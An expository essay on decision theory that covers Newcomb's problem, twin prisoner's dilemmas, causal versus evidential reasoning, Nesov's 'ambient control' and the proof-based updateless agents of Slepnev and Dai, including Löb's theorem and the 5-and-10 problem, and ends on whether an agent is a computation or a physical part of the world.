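# Ambient control and identity: is an agent an abstract computation or a physical part of the world?

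## How can a choice settle something it does not cause?

A choice usually matters through its effects, as when someone flips a switch and the light comes on. But some choices seem to settle things they have no effect on. If two unconnected computers run the same program on the same input, anyone who learns the result of one also knows the result of the other. In 2010, Vladimir Nesov gave the name "ambient control" to the influence a decision has in such cases. It raises a question about the identity of the agent, meaning whatever makes the choice. If the same decision is made in two places, the agent could be the computation common to both, or it could be a physical thing in one of them.

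### Newcomb's problem

The debate goes back to a puzzle about boxes, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits to the physicist William Newcomb and dates to 1960. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that philosophers learned of it from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick.

A clear box in front of you holds $1,000. An opaque box beside it holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. The predictor has since left, and you know all of this.

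| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice give opposite advice here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that an agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

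For a follower of EDT, the act is itself a piece of news about the box. Someone with 95% confidence in the predictor gets these sums, which the textbook works through in pounds:

- One-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000
- Two-boxing: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

On these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If we replace 0.95 with a reliability of *p*, the two sums are equal when *p* is 0.5005.

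A follower of CDT reads the table column by column instead, because the million is already in the box or not, and nothing you do now will change that. In the left column, where the million is in the box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. In the right column, where it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns, so the probabilities don't affect the choice. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

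People have disagreed about this for half a century. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who had read readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose only one.

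### Two copies of one program

A predictor that good is hard to believe in, and arguments about Newcomb's problem often become arguments about whether one could exist. Thirteen of those 148 letters declared the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Another case does not require such a predictor.

Someone makes an exact copy of a deterministic program, which always produces the same result from the same starting state and input. They put the two copies in rooms far apart and give them exactly the same input. Each copy's only goal is to get money for itself. Each has two buttons. "Cooperate" sends $1,000,000 to the other copy, and "defect" keeps $1,000 for the copy that presses it.

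The four possible payoffs are those of the table above with new labels: read "the other copy cooperates" for the full box and "the other copy defects" for the empty one. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, used the same sums for two human prisoners. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each of two parties does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both do better if both cooperate. Lewis argued that it is simply two Newcomb problems side by side. In his analysis the million has to depend on some process that could serve as a prediction of the agent's choice, and the agent has to be unable to affect that process. Running a replica of the agent would do, and so would watching a fellow prisoner who thinks alike. The replica may even be a pattern of bits, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. (Some writers add that you might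 then be the replica yourself.)

Now suppose that a copy which follows CDT starts out 99% sure that its twin will defect. It cannot affect what the twin does, so it keeps the remaining 1% the same while it compares its two options:

- Defect: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000
- Cooperate: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So it defects. Starting with a different probability would not help, because the same chance of a million is used in both calculations, and defecting always comes out $1,000 ahead. A follower of EDT uses a probability that depends on the act. Given that this copy cooperates, the twin is certain to cooperate, so cooperation is worth $1,000,000. Given that it defects, the twin is certain to defect, so defection is worth $1,000.

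The trouble with $11,000 and $10,000 is that neither is an amount anyone in this situation should expect. A copy that cooperates receives $1,000,000 every time, because its twin has pressed the same button. A copy that defects receives $1,000 every time. To get the CDT figures one has to give some weight to cases in which the two copies press different buttons, and there are no such cases unless a machine breaks down. As forecasts, then, both figures are wrong, and the copy is in a position to see it. (A defender of CDT will answer that they were never meant as forecasts, a reply that comes up below.)

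### Why the copies agree

No signal passes between the rooms. Both copies start in the same state and receive the same input, so the same instruction takes them to the same next state, and this holds for every step up to the press of a button. A fault in one machine could make the copies diverge, but putting more distance between them could not.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6288 and 1048 and one shows 7336, the other will too, barring an accident such as a cosmic ray in the circuitry. This holds even if the calculators differ in design. For example, one might add the digits column by column in base ten, while the other converts both numbers to binary, adds them, and converts the total back. The calculators would then run different programs, or texts of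 instructions, but both programs would carry out the same computation, the sum of 6288 and 1048. The result of that computation is 7336 whether or not any device ever works it out. An instance is one physical run of a computation, at one place and time. There are two instances here, and repeating the calculation on either device would add a third.

In these terms, the copies in their rooms share the same program and computation, and differ only as instances. Newcomb's predictor may be less similar to the agent than the copies are to each other. Its notes on scratch paper can lead to the same result that the agent's brain will reach, even though they are nothing like a brain.

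A logical link is a dependence between two outcomes that holds because both follow from the result of one computation, and not because one causes the other. The two calculator displays have such a link. One might suspect a common cause behind it, since calculators on Earth owe their existence to much the same history of mathematics and engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a pair of calculators on different sides of the universe, whose makers discovered arithmetic independently. Those would agree as well, and no shared history would explain it. Coincidence, on the other hand, makes no link at all. If a calculator in Paris is pink and one in Tokyo happens to be pink too, then a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo as pink as before. (Their own term, subjunctive dependence, is wider than "logical link" and takes in causal dependence as a special case.)

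Even if the result already follows from the program, the copy still has something to decide, because it does not yet know the result. This is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Anybody who can add but has not yet added 6288 and 1048 is in that state for a few seconds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program you know. If the program's input depends on a coin toss you did not see, you have to look at the coin to know the output. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, you can find the answer by thought alone. Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every true statement about the digits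 of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2, since the one follows from the other.

The copy in its room has the same relation to its own choice. It could have its complete code printed on the wall and still not know which button that code leads it to press, and it finds out by deciding.

Newcomb's own variant of the problem tests whether this makes sense. The predictor writes an integer on a slip of paper in the second box, and you get the million only if the integer is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if the forecast is one-boxing. This seems to require your choice to make a number prime, which is impossible. Nozick replied, on behalf of believers in backward causation, that your choice would affect which number the predictor wrote, but not whether that number was prime. Someone who believes in logical links can give the same reply without backward causation. Your act and the number on the slip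 both follow from the result of one computation, and neither changes which numbers are prime.

### The case for taking both boxes

A two-boxer can accept all of this about calculators and still take both boxes. Nozick made the point with a story about a man who does not know which of two candidates was his father. One of them had a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and inclines them to scholarship. The son would prefer to be an academic, but choosing that career would be evidence that the carrier was his father, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the son's choice changes what he has reason to believe about his ancestry but not the ancestry itself. A defender of one-boxing has to explain why it is any better than the son's reasoning.

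The one-boxer can appeal to logical links to distinguish the two cases. The predictor's forecast depends on what you decide, because the predictor has worked through your deliberation, whereas the son would carry the gene or not whatever he decided. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction, using a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer instead of the gene.

That deals with the comparison, but the simplest argument for two-boxing does not need one. By the time you choose, the contents of the opaque box are fixed, and you will get them either way. The only thing still open is whether you also get $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical friend who helped to prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for you. The friend would signal "both" whether the opaque box is full or empty, so you already know what someone who has seen all the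 facts would advise.

One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, but the textbook's answer for the two-boxer is that one-boxing did not make them rich. People who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and the ticket is not the cause. On this view, one-boxers could take either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and they took the smaller sum. Nozick pointed out that two-boxers expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor, contrary to what many of Gardner's correspondents supposed.

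Making the predictor infallible does not change the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent who one-boxes facing a perfect predictor is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. The entry allows that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, since that would help get the box filled, but denies that one-boxing itself is rational when the agent chooses. Lewis likewise holds that the prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma should defect "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike".

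The two sides agree on the payoffs, and they can agree that the copies will match. They disagree about what to hold constant when a chooser asks, "What if I did the other thing?" A causal decision theorist holds constant everything the act does not cause, including the twin's choice. The theorist uses the $11,000 and $10,000 to compare the two acts on that basis, not to predict anyone's winnings.

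The identical programs are a harder case for this position than the boxes. When the predictor is right 99% of the time, a person can occasionally leave with $1,001,000, but a program cannot defect while its copy cooperates unless one of them malfunctions. It seems odd to base a choice on the payoff from that outcome. The case for cooperating also has a difficulty. If the program in fact leads to "defect", asking what would happen if it led to "cooperate" is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason about such questions, and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT.

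The argument for cooperation also relies on the word "I" but leaves unexplained which of the two copies, if either, it refers to. Yudkowsky and Soares give their cooperating twin this thought: "My twin and I follow the same course of reasoning—this one." Both twins have the thought, and "this one" refers to the same reasoning each time. As far as the decision goes, there might as well be a single agent deciding once. But the payoffs require two agents, because each program wants the money for itself and has no interest in what the other receives, so "I" has to refer to the program in one room only. If you are the computation, you would seem to be in both rooms, and then it is unclear who the other party is. If you are one of the machines, the other is a separate machine that happens to reach the same result, and nothing in your thoughts distinguishes you from it.

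## How can an agent control a program that takes no input?

Whatever the agent turns out to be, it has to work out that its choice determines what happens elsewhere. In an ordinary control problem, it is given this information. Someone who wants to keep a room at twenty degrees has a dial and a rule that gives the temperature for each setting, and only has to find the best setting. Nesov (2010) argued in *Controlling Constant Programs* that an agent can control a program even without such a dial. His examples are constant programs, which seem impossible to influence because they take no input and their code alone determines their output.

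The problem comes up whenever an agent is part of the world it acts on. A complete description of that world already includes the agent and whatever it will do, and nobody outside the world supplies an input. *Embedded Agency* describes such an environment as not being of type "function".

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Nesov's first program is a model of Newcomb's problem, which he took from Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the same online discussions. In it, `agent()` is a constant program that returns 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. The world program works out how much money the agent gets. With the layout slightly changed, it looks like this:

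```
world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1000    if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first line is the predictor, which makes its forecast by running the agent. The second line is the choice. Neither call to `agent()` is a variable we can set. `agent()` takes no input either, so we could replace both calls with its full code, which would leave one long program with a single output and no variable to set.

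In the second version, the predictor uses a program of its own:

```
world2():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent2() == 1, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1000    if agent()  == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Here `agent2()` returns the same result as `agent()` but need not resemble it in any other way, like the calculator that adds in binary and the one that adds in base ten. An agent that searches `world2()` for its own code will find that code only once, in the second line. If it concludes that it controls only that line, it will treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

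A reader of Nesov's post suggested the simpler method of replacing every call to `agent()` with 1, running the program, doing the same with 2, and choosing whichever number pays more. This works for `world()`. In reply, Nesov pointed the reader to `world2()`, where the substitution leaves `agent2()` unchanged, so 2 always comes out $1,000 ahead.

The third version has a dial:

```
world3(action):
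    opaque = 1000000 if agent2() == 1, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1000    if action   == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The value of `action` is whatever `agent()` returns, so the problem is the same as in `world2()`. But the parameter makes it easy to notice that the $1,000 depends on the agent's decision and to overlook that the $1,000,000 depends on it just as much. Nesov called this "explicit dependence bias". His remedy is to put `agent()` back in place of the parameter, forget where the parameter was, and work out every dependence from scratch.

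A causal decision theorist would say the parameter is in the right place, because it marks the one thing the act causes. Nesov's programs do not refute this, because he assumes that the agent's task is to maximize the world program's output. Returning 1 is better by that standard.

### Choosing by proof

The agent cannot find these dependencies by running the world program. A run of `world()` calls `agent()`, and if `agent()` began by running `world()`, the two would go on calling each other for ever. A few weeks before Nesov's post, Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had described an agent that reasons about the code instead. He offered it as a precise version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed the year before. The agent has the complete source code of itself and of the world, and it does the following:

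1. It searches for formal proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "`agent() == A` implies `world() == U`", where A is an action and U is a payoff.
2. When the search ends, it picks out the largest U it has found.
3. It returns the A that goes with that U.

To use this on `world2()`, the agent also needs a proof that `agent()` and `agent2()` return the same result, which Nesov's example takes as known. It can then reason as follows:

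- Suppose `agent()` returns 1. Then `agent2()` returns 1 as well, so the opaque box holds $1,000,000. The second line adds nothing, and the total is $1,000,000.
- Suppose `agent()` returns 2. Then `agent2()` returns 2 as well, so the opaque box is empty. The second line adds $1,000, and the total is $1,000.

The first total is larger, so the agent returns 1. Neither argument relies on how the agent decides, but both require the two programs to have the same result. Without that equality, action 1 could pay $1,000,000 or nothing, action 2 could pay $1,001,000 or $1,000, and the agent could prove no definite payoff for either. Most of the work of deciding is therefore finding such equalities, and no general method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they have the same result. Slepnev wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still weigh alternatives.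 He did not claim that anyone could use his procedure in practice.

Nesov calls the two implications together a "moral argument" for action 1, meaning a statement whose proof entitles the agent to act in a certain way, with no reference to ethics. Once the agent finds the proof, its program makes it return 1, without the agent going on to prove "I return 1" from the moral argument. This matters because an agent that can prove what it is going to do has problems.

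The code of `world2()` already fixes its output, but in Nesov's account the agent can still control that output because the agent's decision is part of what fixes it. Consider a statement about the agent's own decision, such as "`agent()` returns 1". The agent usually cannot work out beforehand whether the statement is true, but it can make it true or false by deciding. The decision then also settles whatever follows from the statement, including the output of `world2()`. Nesov calls this ambient control. The agent has it over any outcome that it can connect by inference to statements about its own decision, wherever the outcome lies.

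### The action not taken

Suppose the agent has returned 1, having also concluded that returning 2 would lead to $1,000. Since its code fixes its output, it could not have returned 2. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the agent's conclusion about returning 2 is true. But "if `agent()` returns 2, the payoff is $5" is also true, as it would be with any other sum. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

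Philosophers have a similar problem with ordinary language. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, considers the sentences "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is". The two seem incompatible, but the orthodox theory makes both true, because it counts every conditional with an impossible antecedent as true and whales presumably could not have been fish.

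The agent therefore compares an informative implication with one that is true only because its premise is false, and it still chooses well. Slepnev himself called the reason "very weird". The agent acts on the implication with the highest payoff, which makes that implication's premise true, so the agent gets that payoff.

Despite the empty implications, the agent finds only one payoff for each action if the formal system is consistent and the search is long enough to include the extra steps below. Suppose the agent proved that action 2 pays $1,000 and also that it pays $2,000. It could then prove that action 2 leads to a contradiction and, since anything follows from a contradiction, that action 2 pays a billion dollars. It would prefer this to the million and take action 2. The premise would then be true, so the formal system would have proved that one program has several different outputs,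 which a consistent system cannot do.

To the agent, then, taking both boxes and getting $1,000 looks like a coherent outcome, because the agent never finds the proof that it isn't. Slepnev concluded that he had started with deterministic programs and ended up with "a workable concept of 'could'".

Textbook decision problems usually come with a table that gives the payoff of every act, including the acts the agent will not choose. Nesov also concluded that an agent does not need this table. If it has definitions of itself and the actual world, it can recover the table's rows as it proves things, and it only has to place a value on the actual world.

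An early commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that the argument shows only that the winning implication comes true. It does not show that the agent would have received the other payoff if it had chosen differently, and it is not clear what that would mean outside the procedure. The commenter then imagined an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. In its world, action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. A faulty source of probabilities makes the agent 99% confident that if it takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs turn out to be true, but the one about action 1 is true only because the agent did not take action 1.

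### Proofs that make themselves true

The same thing can happen to Slepnev's agent, even though it relies on proofs. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it can prove any payoff for that action.

How much harm this does depends on how the agent searches. If it keeps looking for the largest payoff, it will eventually prove an enormous one for the action it has ruled out, and take that action. This is the contradiction described above, so a consistent system never rules the action out in the first place. An agent that stops at the first payoff it finds for each action lacks this protection. It might prove that if it takes the better action, its payoff will be zero, and so choose the worse one. Because it never takes the better action, the statement it proved is vacuously true, and the agent never discovers a mistake.

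Löb's theorem explains how an agent could prove, before deciding, that it will not take a certain action. The theorem applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if X has a proof in this system, then X is true", then it can also prove X.

*AI cooperation in practice*, an earlier post by Slepnev, poses a simple puzzle about a program that checks every possible proof up to some huge length, looking for a proof that the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. If the length limit is large enough, the program returns 1, although both results look equally possible. The proof system can prove that if such a proof exists, the program returns 1, because that is how the program works. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the program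 finds it.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this kind of reasoning can ruin an easy decision. An agent may take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of what each action pays and keeps the first one it finds. The argument goes like this:

1. There is a proof that taking the $5 pays $5, and the agent finds it.
2. Suppose there is also a proof that the agent takes the $5. Then there is a proof that it does not take the $10, and so there is an empty proof that taking the $10 pays $0.
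3. Suppose the agent comes to this empty proof before the ordinary proof that the $10 pays $10. It then compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
4. So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that the agent takes the $5.

The agent ends up with $5. This is the "5-and-10 problem", and the useless implication about the $10 is a "spurious counterfactual". The argument works only if the agent knows something about the order in which it will find proofs. Otherwise it cannot get from "there is a proof" to "I will find it first". Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument cannot work for every order. If it did, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

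A valid proof can lead an agent to a worse action even when another program finds the proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing this danger and describes an agent that receives a proof from another program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and the alternative yields 10. The other program looks for a proof that action 1 is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists, because the agent would act on it and so make its conclusion true. The agent checks the proof, takes action 1 and gets 5.

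Slepnev worried more about this happening by accident. Suppose the program for the world has to do a long calculation before it returns the 10. An ordinary proof that this action is better has to follow the whole calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A proof searcher that begins with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs could therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might even choose correctly for a spurious reason.

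### Taking the action one has ruled out

Nesov fixed this by adding a rule: if the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it must take that action immediately. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe".

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, used the rule in an agent whose behaviour in Newcomb's problem he could prove. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program would ever stop. With it the agent can find out at once whether a statement has a proof, however long. The agent works in a formal system, for example PA, and has three steps:

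1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for every action, find a payoff that the system proves the action leads to.
3. Take the action with the highest of these payoffs.

The system can prove from the world program's code alone that action 1 pays $1,000,000 and action 2 pays $1,000. Slepnev then has to show that the system proves no other payoffs. Suppose it also proved that action 1 pays $42. Action 1 can't pay both amounts, so the system would prove that the agent does not take action 1. The agent's first step would then make it take action 1, and the system would have proved something false. This cannot happen if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only the opaque box.

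In a sound system the agent never uses the first step, but including it breaks the circle in the 5-and-10 problem. A proof that the agent does not take the $10 would now lead the agent to take it, so the proof can no longer help make its conclusion true. The agent also needs no limit on the length of proofs, which Slepnev disliked as an arbitrary number that nothing in the world program could justify.

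No real computer can be a halting oracle. An agent without one can apply the rule to whatever it proves within a fixed number of steps, but its programmer has to know roughly how long the ordinary proofs will be. The guarantee also covers only problems in which every action has a provable payoff. If some action has none, Slepnev's program gives up. Such proofs tend to be missing in games between agents that differ. In the comments, Slepnev called the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial for agents with an oracle when their payoffs and algorithms are identical, but admitted to having "no foothold at all" when the payoffs differ.

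Later researchers restated the approach in provability logic, a branch of logic for statements about what a system can prove. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates the oracle version for readers who prefer formulas to algorithms. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the same logic to programs that play the dilemma once and can read each other's source code.

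The perverse rule may be hard to avoid. Benson-Tilsen studied agents that go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. He showed that the only orders that guarantee the best result, whatever the actual payoffs are, start with the highest possible payoff for every action. If such an agent proved that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action has this highest payoff, and it would take an action for which it had proved this payoff. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule.

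Benson-Tilsen still found the result unsatisfying. An agent that follows the rule deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. They need the probability of each outcome given an action, which is ordinarily undefined when they are certain they won't take that action.

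The rule also fails to exclude some misleading proofs. In an example from *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 looks better. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

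Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 yields 10, meaning it proves "if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent". PA can also check the agent's computation and prove that the agent takes action 1. Together, these prove in PA that PA is consistent. But Gödel showed that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

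PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Nesov's rule would not help, because PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. Such a proof would again amount to a proof that PA is consistent. Yet it is very hard to believe that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. So even without a spurious proof of the earlier kind, an implication that an agent can prove may not describe what its action would lead to.

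### What Wei Dai left open

Slepnev and Nesov were both filling a gap in a year-old proposal, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks you to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and perceptions. You have to choose an output, Y, by considering what follows from S returning Y rather than something else.

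Every program that runs S on X will receive Y, and Dai calls what follows from this the "computational consequences" of the choice. Your choice also determines what happens in programs that do not contain S but contain some S′ that always has the same output. Dai calls this wider class "logical consequences", and it also covers an S′ that returns only the first bit of S's output. These two cases are essentially the situations in `world()` and `world2()`. Dai treats the physical universe the same way, as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, or more generally as a mathematical object with S embedded in it.

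You may not know which program the universe is, so Dai gives S a list of candidates. A possible history of the first candidate is E₁, a possible history of the second is E₂, and so on. The utility function U assigns a value to every combination of histories. For each output Y, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine supplies P_Y, the probability of each combination if S returns Y. The agent then picks the output with the highest expected utility:

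EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

Nothing in this procedure tells the agent to discard the candidates or histories that its observations rule out. That is why the theory came to be called updateless, and it can change what the agent does. In one of Dai's examples, an agent that has $100 faces a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen the coin land heads and cares only about what can still happen will refuse. Dai's agent continues to count the tails case, because its answer to the request also settles the prediction. If the predictor is accurate and both sides of the coin are equally likely, the figures are:

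- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

In later versions of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy, which specifies what to do for every possible observation. This also explains how Nesov's `agent()` can work without input. Nesov told a reader that an agent that responds to what it sees can still make "a single conditional choice" unconditionally. The agent chooses the policy first, and its observations only determine which part of the policy it carries out.

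Dai left open how the mathematical intuition subroutine should work because nobody had a general theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. Slepnev replaced the subroutine with a proof search. Nesov called the resulting line of research ambient decision theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* defines it as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematical proof, instead of the intuition subroutine.

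Replacing the unspecified component with proof search lets us prove theorems about what the agent will do. But when the agent cannot find a proof, it has no basis for choosing, whereas Dai's agent could still form an opinion. Spurious proofs point to a problem for both approaches. Slepnev concluded that a module that provides only valid arguments can still lead an agent to choose any action at all. This can happen because the decision also depends on the module's output about actions the agent will not take, and formal logic by itself places no limit on what is true of those actions.

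### Control without a world program

The world program is less important to this scheme than it looks. One reader of Slepnev's post objected that many different programs have the same output, so a program seems a clumsy way to represent what an agent cares about. Nesov replied that the agent works with the definition of the payoff, not the output itself. If it already knew that the payoff was $1,000,000, it would have nothing left to control. The agent can also learn something from one definition that it could not learn from another.

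Such a definition can also be given in a logical theory instead of as a program, as Nesov did in his next post. He started with an ordinary system of axioms and added two symbols, one for the action the agent actually takes and one for the utility that actually results. Each symbol has its own definition, and neither definition needs to mention the other. A moral argument now has the form "if the action is 1, the utility is 1,000,000". Nesov calls the definition of the utility the agent's preference.

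A preference here defines one fixed quantity, and the agent decides so that this quantity turns out as large as possible. Economists normally think of a preference as a ranking of possible outcomes, but here the other possible outcomes appear only as the agent works out what would follow from each of its actions.

With a theory in place of a program, an agent can also have preferences about things that no program could calculate, such as infinite structures. Dai had already suggested that people might care directly about mathematical objects, in which case a decision theory should apply to them whether or not they exist physically. In principle, then, anything we can define is a candidate for control. In practice most definitions give the same result whatever the agent does. No decision makes 7 composite, and an agent that tries to prove otherwise will find the same answer under each of its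 actions. (None of this explains how to turn what a person wants into such a definition. Dai listed that as another major open problem.)

So an agent of this kind cannot assume that it controls what is near it or within reach of its limbs. In Nesov's words, it is at first "nowhere and everywhere", and part of its task is to find out how it controls things. In `world2()` it starts with its own code and a definition of the payoff, and nothing marks the lines that depend on it. Even the line for its own action could use a third program, `agent3()`, with the same result, and then the agent's code would appear nowhere in the world. The agent finds its place in the world by proving which parts of the world match its decision.

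Two identical programs in separate rooms would each prove in this way that their decision determines both button presses, and the proof would not single out either room. A reader of Nesov's post saw this as a problem and suggested giving each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma an identifying number, so that the same program could represent both. Nesov replied that it did not seem natural to model different players with the same program.

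## If one decision settles two places, are you in both?

In June 2010, *Poll: What value extra copies?* asked readers of LessWrong, the forum where Dai, Slepnev and Nesov posted their ideas, how much they would value an extra copy of themselves. The copy would live in a separate world identical to the reader's own, with no contact between the two. The informal poll asked whether readers would do a day, a month or a year of hard labour to have one made. One reader answered that such a copy had no value, because worlds with no causal relation to a person should not influence that person's decisions. Two readers also argued about whether a person can control such a world, which led them to argue about what "you" refers to.

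### A log of every program

The reader who believed in such control gave an example in defense of updateless decision theory. A program P runs every possible program on every possible input and writes each step on an output tape. P is very simple, takes no input and contains no reference to any person. But according to the reader, part of P's output depends on what a mathematician ate for breakfast, because one of the programs P runs carries out the computation that made the choice of breakfast.

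P can't run the programs one after another, because some of them never stop. It has to take turns. The LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, in *All of AlephNeil's Comments + Replies*, describes a schedule for a similar task that would work here. Number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting the same program with a different input as a separate one, and number the steps of each program in the same way. P then carries out step x of program n at time

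t = (2x + 1) × 2ⁿ

Program 0 gets times 1, 3, 5 and so on, program 1 gets 2, 6, 10, and program 2 gets 4, 12, 20. Every positive whole number is an odd number times a power of two in exactly one way (counting 1 as a power of two), so P never has to run two steps at once and never skips one.

Suppose program 3 makes the mathematician's choice and reaches its result at step 5. A program for a real brain would be very far down the list. Entry 88 on the tape, which is 11 × 8, then records "eggs" if the mathematician chooses eggs and "toast" if the choice is toast. This assumes that a program can do whatever a brain does when it chooses.

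Both breakfasts appear on the tape whatever the mathematician chooses, because P also runs programs that differ slightly from program 3 and choose toast where it chooses eggs. The mathematician's choice settles only the result of this one computation, wherever P runs it. Still, infinitely many programs on the list make that choice, because adding idle instructions to a program leaves its result unchanged.

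### Who controls the log?

The other reader accepted that the world and P have this logical link. The objection was to saying that "you" control P, which seems to cause trouble whatever "you" means:

- If you are the computation, you control both the world and P. But then you seem to inhabit P just as much as you inhabit the world.
- If you are a particular chunk of the real world, you live only there. But then it is misleading to say that you control P, because the computation that settles P's output also settles what you do.

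The defender was willing to accept the first reading, and answered that controlling P is the same kind of thing as controlling your own world. On this view, causal control is a case of the same relation, and the difference is "syntactic", meaning that it lies in how the description is written. A description of your own world names you as one of its parts, but finding yourself in P takes a fair amount of inference. Slepnev told AlephNeil much the same about his proof-searching agents, which have to find their own copies in the world program.

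The difference may be even smaller than the defender suggested. Everyday descriptions of the world mention people, but a physicist's description might consist of laws and starting conditions, and you would have to search for yourself in that too. An edition of P could also include an arrow pointing to entry 88. Neither description would change where anyone is. If "your own world" means more than a world whose description mentions you, the defender still has to explain what else it means.

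### Does a person control their own arm?

The objector argued that a physical person does not control P because one computation settles both the person and P. But when you decide to raise your arm, the computation that settles what your brain does also settles what your arm does. If that were enough to put P beyond your control, your arm would be beyond your control too.

It can't be enough, because whatever a body does also follows from earlier physical events, at least if physics is deterministic, and few people conclude from this that nobody controls anything. In another LessWrong discussion that summer, Nesov similarly said that an outcome rarely has just one source. A person's preference can cause a choice even though physics also causes it. The calculator in the earlier example shows 7336 both because of the currents in its circuits and because 7336 is the sum of 6288 and 1048.

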